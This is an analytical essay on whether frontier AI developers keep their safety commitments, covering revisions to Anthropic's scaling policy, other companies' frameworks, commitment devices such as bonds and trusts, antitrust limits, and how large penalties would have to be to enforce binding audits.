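### Before and after the finding

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, so the government builds the levees. People foresee this and build there anyway. The government meant what it announced, but its preference changed once the houses were built. Economists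 call this time inconsistency.

A developer can be in the same position. Suppose that customers value the developer's promise more highly than in the base case of the payoff model, so that T is $0.4 billion instead of $0.2 billion (these figures are also invented). Before the run, the developer knows that there is a one-in-five chance of an adverse finding. A promise to obey any such finding costs an expected $0.3 billion and earns $0.4 billion, so the developer has good reason to make the promise and mean it. But if the auditor then reports a fault, obeying costs $2 billion and ignoring the finding costs $0.5 billion, so breaking the promise saves $1.5 billion.

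Breaking a promise also damages a company's reputation. If the damage costs the developer $0.4 billion, the developer keeps the promise only while D is below $0.9 billion.

| Cost of obeying, D (invented) | No promise | A promise the developer can revise | A promise it cannot escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3bn | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| $0.7bn | Ignores | Obeys | Obeys |
| $1.2bn | Ignores | Ignores | Obeys |
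| $2.0bn | Ignores | Ignores | Obeys |

The revisable promise changes the developer's behaviour only when D is between $0.5 billion and $0.9 billion. Below that range, the developer would act the same way without the promise, and above it, the developer breaks the promise. If the most dangerous faults are also the most expensive to fix, the developer is most likely to break the promise when a fault is most dangerous to the public.

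Outsiders who understand this will put little trust in a revisable promise. Suppose D is equally likely to be anything from zero to $4 billion. A promise that the developer can't escape would change its response to 87.5% of adverse findings, compared with 10% for a revisable one. If customers rewarded the two promises in proportion to these percentages, the revisable one would earn about $0.05 billion instead of $0.4 billion. The revisable promise might then hold even less often than the table shows, because the developer would have less trust to lose by revising it. But customers who don't check the terms might still pay the full $0.4 billion, which gives developers a good reason to offer revisable promises.

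A developer seldom has to break a promise openly, because it can rewrite the promise first and then comply with the new version. OpenAI in effect did this when it narrowed its pledge on embedded evaluators. Developers have a longer record of rewriting the commitments in their published safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. It promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not meet the level they required. It also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and described its main commitments for the next level, ASL-3, as "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a request from the British government,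 Anthropic called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic also wrote in the 2023 policy that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could imagine loosening its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

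By May 2025, Anthropic had softened its position on rivals. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than it had. But it said in a footnote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

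The unilateral pledge disappeared in February 2026 with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead over everyone else, and the promise lapses when the lead does. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards. In a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when a delay would cost the most, Anthropic has promised no delay at all. (It said in April that it would remain free to pause in other circumstances, but it had that freedom anyway.)

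Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions. The table shows some of the smaller ones, including a July 2026 revision that appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Version | Earlier term | Later term | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test models for dangerous abilities every three months | Every six months | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
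| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, and outsiders are more likely to misuse one by getting around its safeguards |
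| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic consults its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when choosing external reviewers | The trust must approve the choice | None in the log |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance receive unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees do; the others get a lightly redacted version | The company has grown, and some of the information is very sensitive |

The October 2024 change followed a small breach, which Anthropic disclosed itself. The company had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it responded partly by doubling the interval between rounds. A company that wanted to escape a more important deadline could do the same.

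The change of May 2025 is harder to defend, because it came in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone with standing access to the systems that process a model's parameters, or the ability to request temporary access. So the security standard no longer had to stop the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic's reasoning about the threat may be sound. However, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, later wrote that protection against such employees would have been "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives his own views rather than the company's.)

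No outsider had to agree to any of these changes. Anthropic's board approves each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of the board's members. The trust is more independent than the chief executive, but the board does not need its approval for a revision. One reader, in a critique of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, doubts that the trust is a meaningful check in practice.

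An auditor who checked Anthropic against its own policy could have reported full compliance before and after each change to that policy. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. An auditor would also need to compare versions of the policy and report which conduct would have failed under the old version.

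### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

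Anthropic's second reason is that governments have been slow to act. It had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would see the danger and help impose safeguards on everyone.

A single company may also be unable to meet the higher levels of its own policy. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but preferred to rewrite the policy openly before it reached them.

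Karnofsky goes further and argues that a unilateral pledge to pause was never a good idea. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and he regrets that people read it as "binding ourselves to the mast", though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Karnofsky helped invent these policies, but he doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of one. This is close to what Kydland and Prescott would predict.

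Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate whose criticism of the leaked bill drew a long reply from Amodei, counts version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. He thinks the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. thezvi reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic's weakening of its commitments "was expected to happen", and that Karnofsky's attitude to government regulation was the greater disappointment. One comment is weak evidence, but its author had discounted the promise as an informed outsider should under the payoff model.

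The record fits the model fairly well. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, which it says it could do alone and at reasonable cost. Karnofsky thinks the next levels would have required a pause, possibly for years, and the company dropped its pledge before any such pause was required. But a company that cared only about the public might also have dropped the pledge if it had become convinced that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

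### Other frameworks

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

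OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that one company's restraint achieves less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. Its conditions are sensible, and having to announce an adjustment gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, without needing any outsider's agreement. A sceptic would add that two developers with such clauses could each cite the other's lapse to justify their own. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it could weaken them, but strength is hard to compare when the two companies use different safeguards.

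Google DeepMind promised less from the beginning. When it published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it wrote that "the Framework is exploratory and we expect it to evolve significantly". *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes this as an example of good practice. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Again, no outsider had to agree to the change. A company that makes so few firm promises is unlikely to break one, but customers have little reason to trust that it will stop when stopping is expensive.

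California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, so a promise in that document carries a legal risk that a voluntary promise might not. To meet this requirement, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It says it keeps the two separate so that the Responsible Scaling Policy can stay focused on the most important measures, and because the law defines some terms differently.

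Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than the voluntary policy and objects that it has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Internal use matters because a developer may run its most capable models inside the company for months before release. According to thezvi, Amodei again defends the approach by citing the need for flexibility. If Calvin is right about the framework's contents, Anthropic has let a state enforce only its modest promises, while leaving the ambitious ones in a policy it can revise. That is a predictable response to a law that punishes companies for breaking promises but lets them decide what to promise without anyone else's approval.

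### The case for revisable terms

The best argument for letting developers revise their terms is that companies will promise less if every promise is permanent. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version of Anthropic's policy if he had known that people would treat loosening it later as dishonourable.

In his 2024 essay he also argues that nobody knows enough yet to write good permanent rules. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of an accident because they focus on a limited set of events that damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators can ask for studies of a medicine's effects on health. But a developer that wants to know how much a future model would help someone make a biological weapon has no such model to study and no past incidents to count. Mature standards might take decades of research, and waiting for them would leave today's models without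 any. He thinks stopping AI development until they exist is unrealistic.

He therefore recommends treating safety policies the way technology companies treat new products. A company should publish a rough version early, see what goes wrong, and improve it. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the first version is and more on whether the company revises it often and resolves the open questions it listed.

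Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it gave many departments a shared public goal. He is less sure that it improved security. The ASL-3 standard concentrated effort on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He worries that Anthropic neglected duller work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack, a mistake that a permanent rule would have preserved.

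Karnofsky also complains that severe consequences distort judgment. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring a model dangerous enough for ASL-4 could force a very damaging pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. That doesn't mean the consequences should be milder. The pressure was harmful because the people deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold worked for the company that the pause would hurt. An outside auditor could make that decision instead, although the company might then pressure the auditor.

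He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year. A delay that long would usually prevent the developer from changing the terms during a training run of a few months, but nothing guarantees such a delay. Version 2.2 took effect about six weeks after version 2.1. In 2025 Anthropic promised to update the public policy before any change took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish a change the same day the change takes effect.

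Suppose a developer writes ten rules in 2023, and by 2026 three have proved to be mistakes. If it can't revise the rules, it has to keep following those three. If it can revise them freely, it will drop the three but might also drop two good rules that have become expensive to follow. Outsiders would then see five deletions, each with a plausible explanation, and might not be able to tell which rules were mistakes.

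### Telling learning from retreat

When a company changes its terms, outsiders can look at when it made the change, what it had learned, which terms it loosened and who agreed, though they can't know its motives.

A change is less suspicious if the company announces it long before the rule would apply. Anthropic stresses that it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher safety levels, which is better than doing so after a model had crossed a threshold. But Karnofsky writes that its leaders already saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic also said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a lower threshold, for AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing that one wouldn't in itself have required a pause. The timing of the May 2025 insider exemption is more suspicious,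 since it arrived just as the security standard came into use.

A far-sighted company could pass this test by weakening its terms early. Even then, the notice would give customers and legislators time to respond before the danger arrives.

A change should also follow evidence that the company didn't have when it made the promise. Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were hard to apply. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. But it had already considered careless rivals in 2023 and decided that they were no excuse. It cited the 2024 RAND report in version 2.2, when the pledge to pause was still in force. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The new evidence therefore supports redefining the thresholds more than it supports dropping the pause.

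A company that loosens only its most burdensome terms is probably retreating. Version 3.0 dropped the pause and added regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and outside review of some of the reports. These additions are worth having, and they take staff time and can embarrass the company, but none of them stops a training run. Karnofsky would reply that Anthropic dropped the burdensome terms because they added little safety for the burden they imposed. That reply would be more convincing if the company had accepted some other burdensome duty in their place.

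It also matters whether the change needed approval from anyone who would not bear the burden of obeying the rule. In Anthropic's case, nobody outside the company had to approve it. The April 2026 revision is a small improvement because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto the choice of reviewers. The trust would be a much stronger safeguard if it could also veto revisions to the policy.

By these tests, version 3.0 reflects a real lesson about measurement, but it also retreats from a promise that had become too burdensome to keep. The retreat may have been right, since keeping the pledge could have harmed the public if pausing alone would only have given the lead to a careless rival. But Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023, when it made the pledge and began to earn trust from it.

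Anthropic has also been revising its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, though they may reflect what Anthropic always intended.

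In October, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR's baseline may differ from the policy's, and its range of plausible estimates was wide. But that is close enough to a doubling that another change of definition could determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

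## Commitment devices

A developer that expects to be tempted to break a promise can arrange in advance to be penalized if it does, or to make breaking it impossible. Economists call this a commitment device, and much of the theory comes from Thomas Schelling. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), he described a Denver clinic for cocaine addicts. A patient could write a letter confessing to the addiction, leave it with the clinic, and agree to random laboratory tests. A doctor, for example, might address the letter to his licensing board. If a test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter.

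The arrangement resembles a binding audit because the patient controlled neither the test nor its consequences. But only patients who already wanted to stop had a reason to write the letter. Likewise, even if a device would make a developer keep its promise, the developer may not sign.

### What a device has to cost

In the base case of the payoff model, ignoring an adverse finding saves the developer $1.5 billion, so a commitment device works only if breaching it costs the developer more than that. If the penalty were $1 billion, the developer would pay it, ignore the finding and still save $0.5 billion.

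Signing a device that holds costs the same expected $0.3 billion as any other binding audit, so the developer in the base case still refuses. A heavier penalty makes little difference to that decision, because a developer that always obeys never pays it. Heavier penalties matter more when nobody knows in advance what obeying will cost. If the cost could be anything from zero to $4 billion, a $1.5 billion penalty would secure obedience to only half of the findings, and the penalty would have to exceed $3.5 billion to secure all of them. (All these figures are invented.)

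A commitment device is most useful to a developer that is already willing to accept binding audits. Customers who distrust promises a developer can revise will pay more for a promise that a device makes believable, and this can outweigh what the developer expects to lose by making it. To persuade a reluctant developer, a device must also offer an extra reward or reduce what the developer loses by going first.

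### Joint public pledges

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below thresholds that the company would set itself.

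Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the days before the deadline, so the pledge probably prompted some companies to act. Several other signatories missed the deadline and faced little beyond criticism. Publishing a framework also causes no delay, so the episode doesn't show that a joint pledge can make a company accept a burdensome obligation.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is more specific about audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent board committee is to receive the auditor's reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

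The second passage, read literally, commits the company to obey adverse findings, but the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and its own directors judge whether it has fixed the problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

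Nobody has a clear power to enforce the accord. President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A company that ignored the accord might annoy the president, which could matter if it wanted government contracts, but his reaction would depend on much besides the auditor's findings. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that broke their published privacy policies, on the grounds that they had deceived consumers. It might try the same argument against a signatory that never hired an auditor, though a one-page safety pledge would be an unusual basis for a case.

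### Contracts and deposits

A contract can give an auditor enforceable rights of entry and publication, but if the developer breaches it, courts usually compensate the injured party only for its own losses. An auditor that the developer shuts out loses some staff time and perhaps a fee, while the public, which bears the danger, is not a party to the contract. The two sides could agree in advance on much larger damages, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above the likely loss. A court might instead order the developer to admit the auditor, but the training run could finish before the court decides the case.

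An auditor that depends on a handful of developers for access may not want to sue one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. The auditor and the developer can also agree to weaken the contract at any time, without asking the people who rely on the audit.

Customers could enforce an audit with less risk to themselves. Suppose a contract clause let customers who provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue cancel if an auditor reported that the company had ignored an adverse finding. If they all cancelled, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in sales in a quarter like the third of 2026, but save the cost of serving them. The clause would be credible only if the customers were willing to give up a product they depended on.

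A forfeitable bond doesn't require anyone to make that sacrifice. The developer deposits money with a trustee and loses the deposit if it breaks the agreement, much as mining companies post bonds to guarantee that they restore the land. In the base case, the deposit would have to exceed $1.5 billion, which a large developer could afford. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures that thezvi cites from its S-1.

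The harder question is who decides whether the developer has broken the agreement. In the earlier example, about four-fifths of adverse findings were mistaken, and a bond would force the developer to obey those too or lose its deposit. A quick appeal to a different auditor would help. Forfeited deposits should also go to someone with no say over the finding, since an auditor who collected them would profit from finding faults. Under these terms, only the trustee could release the developer, and only on conditions fixed in advance.

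### Anthropic's charter and trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board could claim to have balanced all three whether it followed an expensive audit finding or ignored it.

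Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so listing gives far more people the right to sue. Shareholders who sued would still probably lose, because the law protects almost any decision that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably make.

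The charter is more useful to a board that wants to obey an auditor. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that hurts shareholders in the near term. After that warning, a shareholder who sued over a delay would have a weak case. But the prospectus does not promise that Anthropic will achieve its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" and quotes the caveat "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

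The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than the charter gives the public, because it can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but a board it controlled could.

The trust's control over a majority of the board may be weaker than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that after the share offering the trust will directly elect three of the seven directors. Shareholders will elect another three, and the founders will hold just over half of the votes. The trust will nominate the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent. Head Topics is a weak source, though Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee.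 If the report is right, the founders could block a seventh director who seemed likely to side with the trust against them.

An empty seat can have a similar effect. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four seats the trust controlled in early October was vacant. The other directors could therefore have split three against three, and the chief executive would have broken the tie.

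The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust is not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly who could dissolve it. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, which favours people with less to lose personally from a delay. This safeguard is thoughtful, but it still leaves the decision with people who run the company or work there.

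The founders' votes also protect Anthropic from investors who might punish it for obeying an audit, but they don't commit Anthropic to obeying, because the founders are just as free to ignore the audit.

### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. Its writers come from two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public. They include Nathan Calvin, the critic of Anthropic's draft bill.

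OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. This is stricter than the balancing Anthropic's charter requires. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on these matters and can halt a model's release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that a commitment device has delayed a frontier model, although he didn't explain what the committee had found or how long the delays lasted. The committee is also part of OpenAI, so it can't replace an outside auditor.

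The attorneys general can enforce the agreements, and they must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of mission or control. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval for several other major changes. This approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because on most questions the company would be asking its own directors for permission. When the groups wrote their review, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

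The groups found OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 commitments they assessed and presumed it was complying with another eight. They listed three possible breaches. Of the remaining four, OpenAI had partly complied with one, the evidence on another was unclear, and two were not yet due. The groups had to presume compliance so often because OpenAI has published little. For example, it has not released the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety decisions.

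One possible breach concerns the duty to put the mission first. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The review does not establish whether anyone told the committee. The decision was plainly bad in hindsight, but that doesn't prove the directors put profit ahead of safety.

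### Promises to investors

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misled them about something important. Their damages depend mainly on how far the share price falls. The Los Angeles Times reports expectations that Anthropic's offering could raise about $100 billion. If news of a broken safety promise lowered the price by 1%, the buyers would lose about $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion needed in the base case. A 2% fall would be enough if the buyers could recover the whole loss.

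However, they would have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it. A developer that sincerely planned to obey its auditors and later changed its mind has broken a promise but hasn't necessarily lied to investors. It can also disclose a new plan in a later filing without anyone's permission.

Prospectus liability is probably better at discouraging concealment. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. A developer that knew of a serious adverse finding would therefore risk a lawsuit by telling investors only that an audit might find something. But investors might be content for the developer to disclose the finding and continue the training run, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

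### Protection for employees

None of these penalties deters a developer that expects nobody to notice the breach. If a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, the penalty in the base case has to exceed $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, and if the chance is 10%, $15 billion. Protecting whistleblowers can make a modest penalty effective by raising the chance of discovery.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not reports to outside auditors. An employee who tells an auditor such as METR about a disabled monitoring system may therefore have to rely for protection on the developer's own policies, which the developer can change. This gap matters more after OpenAI's disputed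 dismissals of three safety researchers.

Legislators could add accredited auditors to the list of people to whom employees are legally protected in disclosing information. An employee punished for speaking to an auditor could then sue the developer, and the developer could not remove the protection by rewriting a policy. A developer could also promise this protection in its employment contracts now. Either way, it could still forbid disclosures unrelated to the audit.

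### Promises that depend on rivals

In the two-developer game, one developer's promise to accept binding audits on its own fails because its rival earns more by staying unbound than by joining. The developer can avoid this by promising to be bound only once its rival is bound on the same terms.

If the rival makes the same promise, both developers are bound and each gains $0.14 billion. The rival can no longer take customers from a developer that is waiting for an audit. If the rival refuses, neither developer is bound and neither gains or loses anything, so each can sign without guessing what the other will do.

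Once the promises take effect, a developer in the game would earn an extra $0.10 billion on the current run by breaking its own, but if its rival then left too, it would lose $0.14 billion on each later run. That loss should keep most developers in, except one that expects the current run to decide the whole race. An adverse finding raises the gain from leaving to $1.5 billion. Conditional promises can therefore persuade developers to sign, but making them comply still requires a bond or a law.

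The developers also have to decide which rivals to name. If they leave out a company that can take their customers, they may still lose money by being bound. But each company they name can block the agreement by refusing. If four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all four sign is 41%.

Treaties have the same problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, still haven't. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. AI developers could similarly agree to be bound once companies with, say, 90% of frontier model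 sales had signed, though they would then have to accept competition from companies that hadn't.

OpenAI's Charter contains an older conditional promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with suitable values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to keep the Charter published, but OpenAI would judge whether a rival met the description. A conditional promise about audits could have a much clearer trigger, such as a named company signing a particular contract.

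By saying it would slow down only with the whole industry, Anthropic has told rivals what it wants but hasn't committed to do anything if they agree. A signed promise to accept binding audits once rivals sign too would be more informative. A developer that refuses audits only because its rivals aren't bound by them should be happy to sign, because the promise wouldn't take effect until they did too. If it still refused, it would presumably have another reason, such as doubts about the tests or a wish to protect its secrets.

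### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses. Competitors gain little protection by making each promise conditional on the others, because a court could easily treat matching promises as an agreement.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held, in effect, that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather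 similar argument.

An agreement on audits would be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down. Courts often accept industry safety standards when the process is fair and the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The developers' case would be stronger if the standard were open to every company, independent experts wrote it, and nobody discussed prices or release dates. A fixed waiting period after every training run would be harder to justify than a delay that applied only when an auditor found a serious fault.

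Developers could ask the Justice Department to review their plan and say whether it intends to challenge it, but a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a legal defence when they follow certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord doesn't create an exemption by itself. But companies are generally free to lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

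The legal risk is real, but it would be a more convincing reason for inaction if a developer had tried and failed to get official approval for a specific audit agreement.

### What has made developers sign

The evidence on commitment devices is thin, partly because some of the strongest ones are still only ideas.

| Device | Status in late 2026 | Public evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
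| Joint pledges | In use | Some companies published their first safety frameworks just before the Seoul deadline |
| Contracts with auditors | In use; largely untested in court | Auditors gained access, mostly on the developers' terms |
| Audit clauses in customer contracts | Proposal | None |
| Forfeitable bonds for audits | Proposal | None |
| Anthropic's charter and trust | In use; untested in an expensive dispute | No known case of the trust delaying a model |
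| OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general | In use | The safety committee formally asked for two delays |
| Prospectus liability | In force; untested for safety promises | None |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California, without covering reports to auditors | None |
| Conditional promises to accept audits | Proposal | None |

The agreements with the attorneys general also show what can make a developer willing to sign. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the two officials could have tried to stop it. In the payoff model, their consent works like a very large increase in T, the value of being bound. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have made all 20 concessions without that incentive. A government or a large customer could bargain for binding audits in the same way, although a developer might be able to find a less demanding customer.

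Like Anthropic before it, OpenAI wrote a separate framework for the law to enforce, and nobody negotiated the terms with it. It published this Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules, and kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the old one. The voluntary framework provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards, but in the one California can enforce, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

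## Laws that require audits, and what refusal costs

A law can make a developer accept an audit it would otherwise refuse, if refusing leaves the developer worse off than accepting. In the payoff model, the law lowers the payoff from refusing by the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the base case, a binding audit costs the developer $0.3 billion and earns it $0.2 billion in trust, so accepting leaves it $0.1 billion worse off. Suppose its annual turnover is $40 billion (an invented figure, like the others) and the law allows a fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. The developer will accept the audit if it thinks refusing carries more than about an 8% chance of paying that fine. Even a certain fine of $1 million would barely matter, because it covers only 1% of the $0.1 billion gap.

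A legal duty may also make the audit worth less to the developer, because customers may be less impressed by a company that had no choice. If T fell to zero, the developer would be $0.3 billion short, and the chance of the fine would have to exceed 25% to make up the difference. But a law that also binds rivals reduces the business a developer loses through delay.

Even a certain fine of $1.2 billion would not make this developer obey an adverse finding, because ignoring one saves it $1.5 billion.

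### Why the power to stop a model matters

A developer can treat a fine as a business expense, but it can't pay to release a model that a regulator is holding back until the developer fixes a fault. Ignoring the finding would then save nothing, because the delay would happen anyway. Legislators also don't have to guess the right sum in advance, because each week of delay costs a developer more when the model is more valuable. If a week off the market costs $0.5 billion, a one-in-five chance of a one-week hold has an expected cost of $0.1 billion, which is enough to close the gap.

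These powers do more damage than fines when the finding is wrong, because a court can refund a fine but can't undo weeks of delay to a sound model. An official could also use them to punish a company for political reasons. Short orders and quick appeals would reduce both dangers.

A regulator that can only block a release cannot control training or internal use, so the table shows how far each law applies beyond release. The Illinois dates and fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the federal ones come from the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

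| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders check | Reach beyond release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission able to fine since August 2026 | Compliance and large-scale risks, when the Commission chooses to evaluate | Some of training; perhaps not models kept for internal research | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
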